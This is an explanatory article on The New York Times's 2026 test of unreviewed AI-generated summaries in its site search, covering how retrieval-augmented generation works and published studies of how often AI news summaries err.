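# The New York Times's test of AI-generated search summaries

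## What did The New York Times test in August 2026?

In the summer of 2026, The New York Times began showing some visitors to its website a new search page with short AI-written summaries of Times reporting alongside links to articles. No journalist or editor reads the summaries before they appear. Max Tani, media editor of the news site Semafor, disclosed the test on 23 August in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (2026). The Times presented the test as an experiment in improving search. The Times Guild, the union unit of about 1,500 Times journalists and other staff, objected that it broke the newspaper's own standards on AI.

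The experiment is small, and each summary is only a few sentences long. It is notable mostly because the Times is running it. The newspaper puts its articles through several layers of editing and fact-checking, and publishes corrections when those fail, but the new page shows AI-generated summaries that haven't been edited or fact-checked first.

### Background

Site search is the search box on a publisher's own website, and it covers only that publisher's material. At the Times it has worked much like a library catalogue. According to the help page *New York Times Archived Articles and TimesMachine*, the search draws on headlines, the full text of articles, the author field, the date range and index terms. Readers can narrow the results by date, section or type of article, and can put quotation marks around an exact phrase. The archive goes back to 1851. Articles published after 1980 are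 available in full text, while older ones may appear only as excerpts with a link to TimesMachine, a collection of digitised newspaper issues open to subscribers. The search returns a list, and readers have to work out which items matter.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, which lets it write fluent prose on request. An AI summary is a few sentences that such a model writes in reply to a query, based on documents the search system has found. Most Americans have seen these summaries on general search engines such as Google or Bing. In an August 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 65% of US adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, including 45% who see them often or extremely often. Another 13% were not sure how often they saw them.

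Answer engines, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI search, answer a question directly instead of only listing links. Google went further in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to search* describes how some queries now take users into an interactive AI interface, where they can ask follow-up questions. The Times's page is much narrower. It does not search the open web, and The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* distinguishes it from a chatbot that takes questions about the world in general.

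Answer engines get much of their text through AI crawlers, automated programs that collect web pages to train an AI model or to answer its users' questions. The Times has fought this use of its work harder than most publishers. It is suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and had spent $36.7 million on lawsuits over generative AI (AI that produces new text or images) by the end of September 2026, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026). In June the paper's publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told an international congress of news publishers that their profession had responded to abuses by AI companies too timidly and with too little unity, as the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)* records. A summariser on the paper's own site is different because the Times chooses which articles the model works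 from, and the links lead back to the Times.

The company earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. Owen reports that it had 13.76 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, 13.22 million of them digital-only, and that it aims to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. According to *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* (Katz, 2026), digital-only subscriptions brought in $421.3 million of the quarter's $768.5 million in revenue, or about 55%. Subscribers pay partly for a searchable archive, which is a separate matter from the fall in traffic from outside search engines that worries the whole industry.

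### How the test became public

In a contract bargaining session in July 2026, Times management told its union, the Guild, that it would test AI summaries in search. The Guild's contract had expired early that year, and AI was already an issue in the talks. Breaker's *NYT labor pains, Telegraph U.S. expansion, Semafor spike summit* listed it among the union's five priorities, along with wages, health cover, remote work and the unionisation of The Athletic, the company's sports publication.

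According to The Next Web, Breaker, Lachlan Cartwright's newsletter about the media business, made the July announcement public on 7 August and described the session as heated. Tani's report followed on 23 August, when the test page was already live and the Times had a statement ready about it. Management and the Guild had also resumed bargaining that month, with the AI clauses unresolved.

Nobody outside the company seems to know what day the page went up. Tani wrote that the paper had rolled it out quietly "in recent weeks". Management spoke of the test as still to come at the July session, so it must have started between then and 23 August.

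Almost everything public about the test comes from one report by Tani. The Next Web, a technology news site, retold it with some additions. So did Abu-Fadel (2026), in *The New York Times tests AI-generated summaries inside its own site search*, published on 25 August on The Media Copilot, a site about AI in the media. According to a notice on the site, an AI system drafted that article and editors then revised it. Neither retelling independently confirms the story, and both are more useful for the unanswered questions they list.

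### The search page

A visitor in the test group who enters a query gets excerpts from Times articles, links to the articles, and AI summaries of several sentences each. Tani describes the summaries as based solely on the Times's own work, which keeps out material from unreliable websites. The Next Web points out that a summary can still misstate accurate reporting.

The evidence for the limit is slightly weaker than the retellings suggest, though nothing contradicts it. The limit appears without attribution in Tani's own analysis, and the Times's spokesperson does not mention it in the published remarks. Abu-Fadel attributes the claim to Times employees, which is plausible because Tani had spoken to several of them the week before.

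It is also unclear whether each summary covers one article or several, because Tani wrote only of "AI-generated summaries of Times reporting." This affects how easily readers can check a summary. They can check a summary of one article in a few minutes by opening that article. But merging ten articles from different years involves choosing which facts are current and which figures to use, and a reader would have to open many of the articles to see whether those choices were sound.

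Graham James, the Times spokesperson, told Tani that the tool was meant to improve reader queries. James called it an "experimental feature" that used the latest technology "to create a better search experience", and said the company constantly tests ways for users "to discover and engage with Times journalism". He did not say what result would count as success. The Times could look for more clicks through to articles or fewer abandoned searches, but improving one could worsen the other, because a reader who is satisfied with the summary has less reason to click.

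Tani reports scepticism in the newsroom, but several Times employees told Tani that the change was necessary because the paper's search tools have long lagged behind its other publishing products, which Tani considers best in class.

A little outside evidence suggests that the newspaper's search worked poorly. On 4 July, in *New York Times search enshittification*, Hirsch (2026) complained to an American Dialect Society mailing list about a search for McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. The search had returned two relevant results, followed by dozens of articles about the World Cup. Hirsch, a paying subscriber, added that the date picker now made users click through the calendar one month at a time, which could mean hundreds of clicks to reach an old article.

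This is one person's experience, and it does not quite match the employees' description of a long-standing weakness, since Hirsch had noticed a decline a few weeks earlier. A summary cannot by itself fix a search that returns the wrong articles. In Hirsch's example, the model would have little but football articles to summarise. It is not clear from anything James or Tani has written whether the Times also changed how its search finds and ranks articles or only added summaries.

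### What was new

Wirecutter, the Times's product-review site, had recently started testing Wirecutter Finder, a search tool that uses AI to turn the site's recommendations into summaries and tips. Tani's article mentions this tool but opens by calling the search-summary feature the Times's first generative AI tool for readers, which is wrong if taken literally.

Some readers of Wirecutter, a Times Company site, were already seeing AI summaries on a search page at least nine months before August 2026. Digiday's *How Wirecutter is switching up its content and audience strategy*, which was online by November 2025, reported that the site had added generative AI to its search the month before. The old search matched keywords. Leilani Han, Wirecutter's director of commerce, told an industry conference that the new one worked as a "product finder" that summarised Wirecutter's reporting on a topic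 and helped readers find the product they were looking for. Han said that it had "definitely" improved click-throughs to product recommendations, but declined to give a figure. Digiday did not use the name Wirecutter Finder, so this may have been an earlier version of the tool or the same one before it had a public name.

Tani's narrower claim, a paragraph later, is accurate. This was the first time the Times's news operation had tested AI text for readers that no Times journalist or editor had vouched for. Unreviewed text here means AI text that reaches readers before anyone in the newsroom has checked it. The claim excludes Wirecutter, which is not part of the news operation, and the AI tools that Times journalists have had for some time, as The Next Web notes, for their own work, where a person handles the output before publication.

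Wirecutter and the newsroom differ in at least two practical ways. Wirecutter may earn a commission when a reader buys something through its links, as The New York Times' *Wirecutter Product Recommendations* explains, so a search tool that leads more people to a recommended product can pay for itself directly, and its managers have an obvious measure of success. The news site has no such measure, or none that it has named. Mistakes on the news site can also be more serious. A bad tip about an air purifier may waste a reader's money, but a false sentence about a named person in a criminal case is much more serious, and on the search page it would carry the authority of the Times.

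"Unreviewed" also needs some care, because a newsroom can supervise AI text without reading all of it. In *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (2025), published by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the Times's AI team described a framework called Stet, named after the proofreader's mark for "let it stand". The team first defined a good summary as a set of standards that a program could score. The system then automatically scored every AI-generated summary against those standards and showed a random sample to human editors, whose judgements helped refine the standards. The team linked this process to the principle that AI systems should never replace humans.

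So the Times had a method for judging summaries in bulk about eight months before the search test became public. Neither James nor Tani mentioned whether the paper uses it on the search page. Using it would not mean that editors had reviewed every summary. If they read one in every hundred, they would learn roughly how often the system goes wrong and in what ways, and could improve it. But they would not catch the mistakes in the other ninety-nine, which readers would already have seen.

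It is hard for editors to review every summary that a search tool generates. An editor can read the summary at the top of an article before publication because there is only one and it stays the same. Search queries come in at all hours, in wording nobody can foresee, and readers expect a reply within seconds. Tani concluded that the Guild's proposed contract clause on human oversight would make the tool impractical. That is probably right if oversight means reading each summary first, but less obviously right if checking a random sample would be enough.

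### What the Times has not disclosed

The statement to Semafor left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the test. The Next Web reported in August that the Times had not said which model writes the summaries, how many readers see them, or how long the test would run. The Times also had not disclosed whether the summaries are labeled, what happens when one is wrong, or whether the feature would expand beyond the test group. Abu-Fadel likewise found no announcement of a wider rollout and no information about labels or errors.

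Without the name of the model, nobody can confidently apply error rates from published tests of AI systems, because models and the systems around them differ. The number of readers in the test is also unknown, and "a small subset of visitors" could still be large. One percent of the site's 13.76 million subscribers would be more than 130,000 people, and visitors without a subscription would add to that. The length of the test matters less, although a test with no announced end can become an ordinary feature without anyone publicly deciding that it should.

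Whether the summaries were labelled as AI-generated is the easiest missing detail to find out, because anyone in the test group could check. Without a label, readers may not know that AI, not an editor, wrote the summary.

The most serious omission is how the Times handles errors in the summaries. When a Times article is wrong, the paper changes the text and appends a correction, and later readers can see both. It is hard to see how that would work for a summary written for one person's query, which the next person may never see. There may be no fixed page to put a correction on, and the reader who was misled may not come back. Tani raised a related worry, that someone hostile to the paper might spend all day trying to make the summariser produce something stupid. A screenshot of the result could circulate long after the summary had gone. The Times also has not said publicly whether it keeps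 a record of what its system writes, which would at least let it establish what a reader saw.

### Developments up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, James's remarks in August appear to be the Times's latest public statement about the test.

The July 2026 version of the Times's search help page describes only the ordinary search, but the test had barely begun by then, if it had begun at all. The Times's Wirecutter help page covered product testing, deals and commissions on 30 August 2026 but did not mention Wirecutter Finder, although Semafor had reported on that tool by name a week earlier. The company evidently does not document its experiments on its help pages, so the absence of search summaries there is weak evidence about whether they exist.

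Since August, the company has talked about AI made by others. On 15 October, Guaglione (2026) reported in *Inside Wirecutter's push to diversify beyond affiliate revenue as AI reshapes discovery* that Wirecutter was adding new categories, franchises and advertising opportunities as AI changed the way people search. On 4 November, when the Times published its third-quarter results, investors asked its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, several questions about AI. One asked whether subscribers might use AI agents, systems that visit sites and carry out tasks for a user, to haggle over subscription prices. Kopit Levien answered that the company was not seeing an effect so far and could permit, restrict or block particular tools. Owen's account of the results does not mention the search page.

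In the same account, Kopit Levien names "human-made journalism" as one of the Times's advantages. The search test does not strictly contradict this, since journalists wrote the articles being summarized, but the summaries themselves are not human-made. Tani had argued in August that taking people out of the process, even in a small way, conflicts with the fundamental value of the paper's journalism in an age of AI. Kopit Levien's phrase adds a little to that tension, but it does not show whether the Times is still running the test, has extended it to more readers or has dropped it.

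## How does a search page write an answer from a newspaper's archive?

The New York Times has not published the design of its search page, so the best guide is the method that other publishers use for similar tools. In that method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds passages relevant to a query and a language model writes an answer from them. The Financial Times and The Washington Post both answer readers' questions from their archives this way, according to Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues' *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), a paper mostly by Times staff about one of the newspaper's internal tools. Such a system would produce the excerpts, links and summaries that Tani described, though other designs could too.

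Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. It joins a search system to a text-writing model so that the model can draw on knowledge absent from its training, as *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains. This suits a newspaper, whose archive grows every day. Retraining a model each time an article came out would be far too slow and expensive, but with this method the model can use a new article as soon as the search system has indexed it.

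### Finding the passages

Most of the work happens before anyone types a query. Software splits each article into passages, often a few paragraphs long, because a 3,000-word article may contain only two sentences that answer a given question. Bending Spoons, which owns the note-taking app Evernote, says it prepares users' notes the same way, cutting each saved note into chunks and processing them separately. Short passages are easier to match precisely, but they lose context, such as who was speaking in the paragraph before. The system therefore has to store the headline, date, section and web address with each passage, because later steps can't recover them otherwise.

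The system can then index the passages by keyword and by meaning. Keyword search usually uses a formula called BM25, which scores a passage higher the more it uses the words in the query. *What is Semantic Search?*, by theaiengineer, explains that BM25 limits how much a repeated word can add and adjusts for length, so that a long document can't rank highest just because it has more words. BM25 works well for names and exact phrases but misses passages that make the same point in different words.

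Semantic search tries to find those passages by comparing meanings. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from pieces of text. During training, the network learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a story about a "blaze" can match a query about a "fire". According to OpenSearch, an open-source search project, this also lets people search with ordinary questions instead of keywords.

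In Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, Zach Seward, whose team builds AI tools for the Times newsroom, described how reporters searched transcripts from an election interference group. The group's members didn't say openly that they would spread misinformation, so searching for the obvious words didn't help. Reporters searched for related topics and concepts instead, which led to a big story before the 2024 presidential election.

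When a query comes in, the system computes an embedding for it and compares this with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a query q and a passage p, each a list of n numbers, it is:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q · p means q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If each list is an arrow in space, the formula gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the arrows' directions.

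The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is a number its designers choose. *ScoreRAG* (2025), a design for generating news stories from earlier coverage, gives the example of a query about how a meeting of US and Chinese officials in Beijing might affect Taiwan's presidential election. With k set to 4, the system returns the four closest items in its database.

Many systems add a second, more careful ranking. The first search has to cover millions of passages in a fraction of a second, so it can only compare numbers computed in advance. A slower model, called a re-ranker, then compares the query with the text of each leading candidate, perhaps fifty in all, and reorders the candidates. Only the top few go on to the language model.

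### Writing the answer

The language model receives the query, the chosen passages and instructions, typically to use only those passages, keep the answer short and indicate which passage supports each statement. The software can then attach links. Links taken from the stored records will lead to real articles, but a web address written by the model may not. A working link shows only that the system retrieved the article, and the sentence beside it may still misdescribe what the article reported.

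The same question can also produce different answers at different times. La Silla Vacía, an independent news site in Colombia, faced this problem when it opened a chatbot on its archive to readers in June 2025. GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*, by two members of the project, describes a spreadsheet of fixed questions and expected answers that they reran whenever they changed the instructions, the model or a setting. They had learned from an earlier experiment that a prompt could work in April and stop working in May because the supplier had changed the model without warning. Such a test can't cover every query, but it can show that answers have got worse.

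The system should sometimes decline to answer. The Washington Post's chatbot draws on eight years of the paper's reporting. Jason Langsner, a product manager there, says in *The Washington Post: how and why we built “Ask The Post AI”* that the hard part was teaching the model to recognise when the paper hadn't covered a subject well enough to give a solid answer. Designers can set a minimum similarity score below which the system declines, or instruct the model to decline when the passages don't contain the answer. The minimum score is a crude test because a passage can closely match a question's subject without answering it. For example, an article about how a fire started will score well on a question about how many people it killed.

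A search page can also be too cautious. If it declined most queries, it would make few mistakes but would not be much use. Spotlight PA, a news organisation in Pennsylvania, built an assistant for the 2024 elections around prepared questions and answers. Outside testers from the University of Pittsburgh analysed more than 3,000 queries and responses and found the tool relatively safe, but in Tech Policy Press' *Lessons learned from red teaming a newsbot* they name balancing safety with effectiveness as the main challenge.

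### A worked example

Suppose a reader asks, "How many people died in the Harbor Street fire?" The fire, the articles and the numbers in this example are invented, and each embedding has three numbers instead of several hundred. The query's embedding is (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The archive holds three passages.

| Passage | Date | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
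| A. "Nine people died in the Harbor Street warehouse fire, the fire chief said." | 3 March | (6, 3, 2) | 20/21 = 0.952 |
| B. "Officials lowered the toll from the blaze to seven after two missing workers turned up alive." | 6 March | (1, 2, 2) | 8/9 = 0.889 |
| C. "The city council voted to require yearly inspections of old warehouses." | 20 May | (0, 3, 4) | 10/15 = 0.667 |

For passage A, q · p is (2 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (1 × 2) = 20. The passage's embedding has a length of 7, so the score is 20 / (3 × 7). Passage A scores highest because its wording is closest to the question. Passage B has the right answer but calls the fire a "blaze" and doesn't name the street.

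With k set to 2, the system gives the model passages A and B, with their headlines and dates, and leaves out C. The model might then write: "Seven people died in the Harbor Street warehouse fire. Officials first put the toll at nine but lowered it after two missing workers turned up alive." The summary is good even though the outdated story ranked first, because the model had both passages and could compare their dates.

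We can add a fourth passage, from 4 March: "The fire that killed nine people on Harbor Street began in a storage room, investigators said." Its embedding is (6, 6, 7), and its score of 31/33, or 0.939, is higher than passage B's. The system therefore selects two early stories and drops passage B, which has the corrected toll. The summary becomes: "Nine people died in a warehouse fire on Harbor Street. Investigators said the fire began in a storage room."

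Both sentences match their sources and both links work, but the death toll is wrong. Researchers call a summary faithful if it contains only claims found in its source passages, whether or not those claims are true. This summary is faithful, so a reader who clicked through to check the death toll would find the same wrong number in a Times article.

A real archive makes this more likely, because a big event produces dozens of stories on the first day and perhaps one later story that revises the figures. The revised figure may also appear halfway down an article about something else.

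### Why old stories win

Similarity scores contain very little information about time. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document amended from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so without some other signal the search can't determine which is in force. Newspaper articles seldom carry such a signal beyond their date, because newspapers don't usually mark old stories as superseded.

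A re-ranker might help, since it works with the text itself. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 re-rankers on facts that had changed since 2020, such as who coaches a football club. They took passages from old and new versions of Wikipedia pages and wrote 3,658 questions in two forms, one asking outright for the latest fact and the other only implying it. Each question came with fifty decoys and one passage containing the current answer. Some decoys were out of date, and others were current but didn't answer the question. The re-rankers also received a timestamp with every passage.

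The re-rankers often placed decoys above the right passage. On a scale where 100 means the right passage always comes first and 50 means it always comes second, the best re-ranker scored about 66 when the question asked outright for the latest fact and 63 when it only implied this. Of the decoys ranked above the right passage, 84% to 98% were out of date, depending on the re-ranker and the form of the question. That range probably overstates the preference for old material, because the researchers had deliberately picked the fifty most similar decoys. If most of those were old, even a random order would put mostly old passages above the right one.

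The same results suggest that passing on more passages would help. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, scored only 48 to 50 but ranked the right passage in its top five at least 97% of the time. Passing on all five would therefore nearly always include the current fact. The language model would then have to work out which passage to follow, and it sometimes fails. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) found that retrieval did better than giving a model all the documents at once, because it filtered out irrelevant ones. But both methods struggled with outdated or conflicting information, and sometimes did worse than a model answering without documents.

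Yadav (2026) reports in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that ordinary retrieval gave the outdated fact 15–40% of the time when the system had to answer. Yadav sells a competing product that retires old facts automatically, so the comparison deserves some suspicion. The test also did not use a newspaper archive. The independent work points in the same direction.

Favouring recent articles can help, but it can also make older ones harder to find, and many people search a newspaper archive for what the paper reported at the time. An and colleagues also measured this trade-off. A method that favours newer documents scored 78 on changing facts, compared with 62 for a standard re-ranker, but it scored only 40 on questions where recency didn't matter, compared with the re-ranker's 61. Their remedy, a more carefully worded instruction to the re-ranker, raised its score on changing facts to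 79 and lowered its other score by less than two points. A blunt preference for new stories would therefore be a poor choice for a newspaper archive, but the problem looks at least partly fixable.

Queries that specify a time are also difficult. Someone who asks what officials believed on the night of the fire wants the figure of nine. *T-GRAG* (2025), a paper on systems that store facts as a network of linked items, notes that retrieval often matches the meaning of a query but ignores its time limits. An AI search page could let readers set a date range, as the ordinary search does, or have a model turn "on the night of the fire" into a date filter before searching.

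### Other mistakes a news archive invites

A summary can be wrong because of a retrieval error or a writing error. In a retrieval error, the language model gets the wrong passages, as in the second version of the Harbor Street example. Hirsch's search for McGeorge Bundy was also a retrieval failure. In a writing error, the model gets the right passages but misstates them. Given passages A and B, it might write that nine people died and two were still missing. A better language model could prevent that writing error, but it could not have produced the right toll in the second version, where both passages gave nine.

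Corrections to an article can lead to errors in a summary. A search index holds its own copy of each article and supplies the uncorrected wording until the system refreshes that copy. The correction note can also cause errors because it often repeats the original mistake. If the software separates the note from the rest of the article, it becomes a short passage containing both the wrong fact and the right one, and the software could use the wrong one in its summary.

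The same problem is worse for developing stories. A live page may change many times in an afternoon, and early reports of a shooting or an election are often wrong in ways that journalists expect. Readers of a live page can see that events are still unfolding, but a summary that presents the news as settled fact, like an encyclopedia entry, hides this unless it includes the time of the information and a warning that it may change.

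The archive contains opinion pieces as well as reporting. On the page, readers can tell them apart by the label and the columnist's name, but a passage from the middle of a column may contain only a flat assertion, for instance that the mayor's neglect caused the fire. If the system doesn't pass the label to the model, or the model ignores it, the summary can present a columnist's accusation as the Times's reporting. The designers could exclude opinion pieces, but then a reader looking for a half-remembered column would get a poor result.

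Splitting an article into passages can also separate a quotation from its speaker. Suppose one paragraph introduces a lawyer for the warehouse's owner and the next contains only a quotation: "The alarms worked. Everybody had time to leave." If the article is split between them, the second passage doesn't name the speaker, and the summary may state as fact that the alarms worked. Software can reduce the risk by letting neighbouring passages overlap, or by retrieving the paragraphs on either side of a match. Even when the speaker is included, the model may omit "the lawyer said" to shorten the summary.

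People who share a name are harder to separate. A keyword index matches the letters of a name, and an embedding may not distinguish two businessmen called John Miller who both appear in stories about fraud. The system could retrieve one article about each, and the model could merge the two men into one with a criminal record, even though every detail came from accurate reporting. This is probably the most serious of these mistakes, since it could harm somebody who has done nothing wrong. News organisations can guard against it if their archives reliably tag articles with a unique identifier for each person.

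### What the limit to Times articles prevents

Using only Times articles keeps out other outlets' errors as well as hoaxes, and nobody can plant false information for the system to find without first getting it into the Times. But none of the mistakes in the Harbor Street example needed an outside source. The limit also applies only to the search half of the system. The language model was trained on a wide range of other text and may draw on that training to fill a gap, particularly when the Times passages almost answer the question. RJI's *Building a chatbot trained on your newsroom’s content*, an account of trials with two small American newsrooms, reports that access to a newsroom's articles improved a chatbot's chances of answering accurately but didn't rule out wrong answers.

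The query also comes from outside. A reader can ask why the mayor ordered the fire, and a system built to be helpful may retrieve articles about the mayor and the fire and write an answer that seems to accept the premise. The hostile user Tani imagined could get an embarrassing answer this way, even from a completely accurate archive. A good instruction would tell the model to reject premises that the passages don't support, but this again works only if the model follows it.

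The page is also limited by gaps in the archive. If another newspaper broke a story that the Times never covered, the page will have no article on it to summarise. That does little harm if the page gives no answer, but if it summarises the closest articles it can find, readers may take the result for the whole story.

### The Times's own tools

The newspaper already had several tools that search or summarise large collections of text, all for staff. Echo, which IRE described in 2025, lets any Times journalist apply an instruction to articles from the archive, for example to summarise them or extract quotations. Its makers also let developers elsewhere in the company use it to build their own summarising features. The search page could therefore plausibly have developed from Echo, but nobody at the Times has publicly connected the two.

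Unlike a search page, Echo lets a journalist choose the articles, and editors edit the results before publication. This difference also limits what Stet, the Times's framework for scoring AI summaries, could contribute. Stet checks for writing errors, such as running past two sentences, missing the story's main point or misrepresenting its tone. The wrong summary of the Harbor Street fire would pass all these checks because it accurately summarises two outdated stories. Stet would have to compare the summary with the rest of the archive to catch the error.

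The Times has published far more about the tools it built for the Epstein files. On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released about three million pages of documents, along with emails, images and recordings, about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who died in custody while facing sex-trafficking charges. Isaac Aronow, a member of the Guild's bargaining committee, told The NewsGuild in *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* that colleagues were using semantic search on the files. According to the newspaper's award entry in the Online News Association's *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the Times added semantic search for images and videos to its in-house document platform and separately built an AI agent, the Epstein Files Engine, to answer reporters' questions.

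According to Nguyen and colleagues, a language model turned each reporter's question into database queries, which the Engine ran on the released files, the Times's archive and a feed of other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The Engine then assembled the results into a report with citations. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with standard retrieval-augmented generation, in which the form of the search is fixed in advance. The Engine still finds records before it writes, so it differs mainly in how it searches.

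For a question about a named person, the paper's sample queries search the Times's own articles for the literal name and its variants, and list the newest first. For Harbor Street, sorting by date would have put the corrected toll above the early stories. But matching a literal name doesn't separate two people who share it, and with the Engine, the reporter had to resolve that sort of problem.

The Engine first used embeddings in Diff, a component that looked for duplicate pages. Diff represented each page by 449 numbers: 384 for the meaning of its text, 64 for its appearance and one constant. It flagged two pages as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.92. The team later compared its decisions with a person's judgement of 400 pairs. Diff had caught an estimated 86% of the true duplicates, but only 28% of the pairs it flagged were exact copies. With a threshold of 0.97, 64%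 of its flags would have been correct, but it would have caught only 26% of the duplicates.

No setting did well on both, and whoever sets a search page's minimum score for answering faces the same kind of choice. The errors could also hide pages from reporters, because the sample query leaves out every page that Diff flagged, which would remove many that weren't copies. Some false matches were useful because they were two releases of the same page with different redactions, and one might show a name that the other hid. Nguyen and colleagues treat these matches as a benefit of the tool, which is fair if reporters see them.

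The Engine opened to reporters on 9 February. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 published stories had drawn on its reports. The team told reporters not to trust the Engine's statistical claims, to check every finding against the cited documents, and to do their own additional reporting. Most leads failed these checks. The paper measures how well Diff found duplicates but not how often the Engine's written reports were wrong, so it gives no error rate for the Times's AI writing.

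Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a newsroom agent is most useful as an interface to source material and institutional memory, "not an autonomous writer". Their September 2026 paper does not discuss the public test, which was already running, but it does mention Wirecutter's search and the Financial Times and Washington Post tools. A search page that publishes its own summaries is closer to an autonomous writer than the Engine was, although its summaries are much shorter and draw on edited articles instead of raw documents.

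The Times has since combined several of these functions in News Agent, an internal tool it launched in late July 2026. Staff use it to search the archive, check copy against the stylebook, draft requests for government records and analyse large sets of documents, according to *New York Times combines newsroom AI agents in News Agent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted and human-edited article from November. Reporters can also build their own agents with it. They have to complete training in legal standards before getting access.

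News Agent and the public search page arrived within weeks of each other and search the same archive. They may share software, but the Times has not said whether they do, or which AI models News Agent uses.

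## How often do AI summaries of news get it wrong?

The Times has not published an error rate for its search summaries, and nobody outside the company seems to have measured one. Tests of other AI systems have found faults in 3% to 76% of their answers. The range is wide mostly because the testers set different tasks and counted different things as faults. In the tests most like the Times's page, which gave a model an article to summarise, leading models added something the article didn't support in roughly 3% to 21% of summaries.

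### Assistants answering news questions

One of the largest studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, which makes the test slightly more like a newspaper's site search. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, according to DW (2025), a German broadcaster that took part.

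They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. Some answers cited a page that didn't support them, for instance, or cited nothing at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%. Gemini did much worse than the others, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

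The 20% figure is therefore a better guide than the 45% figure to how often a reader would have come away with a wrong fact. The 20% includes misquotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quote from a BBC article and apparently made up two more.

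Results varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing issues, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates, as in the Harbor Street example. One Copilot answer from late May 2025 named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

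The broadcasters were not neutral, because they were judging how AI companies treated the broadcasters' own journalism and they want regulators to take an interest. But they knew the subjects well, and the blind rating at least prevented them from favouring one assistant over another.

The assistants were also improving. When the BBC compared its own results with those from December 2024, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The comparison covered only 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. The overall fall is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be. The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study; it was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service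 media*, 2026).

More recent work has found similar but milder problems. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff rated the answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many of the answers were accurate and that none repeated the main falsehoods around sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which a count of factual errors would miss.

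### The Times's own investigation of Google

In April 2026 the Times reported that about one in ten of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, was wrong. The Miami Herald also ran the article, under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* At the Times's request, a start-up called Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions built by OpenAI. The Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

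With that many questions, chance could move the result by only about one percentage point. The choice of questions matters more. Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said that SimpleQA contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, and the checker could be wrong.

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so the article put the total at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The arithmetic is correct, since 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion a year, or about 51 million an hour. But the estimate assumes that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions and that nearly all of them produce an Overview, so it is much less reliable than the 9% figure. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) later gave the total as hundreds of thousands an hour, but the Times had written hundreds of thousands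 a minute.

Oumi also checked the links and found that in October, 37% of the correct answers linked to pages that didn't fully support them. By February, Google's answers had become more accurate but harder to verify, because that share had risen to 56%.

In one case, the search found the right page but the model still got the answer wrong. The question was when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The Overview linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which includes Ma, but its answer was that there was no record of his induction. The same mistake could occur on a page that searches only Times articles.

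### Tracing a quotation to its source

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a different task in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. An ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results for every excerpt.

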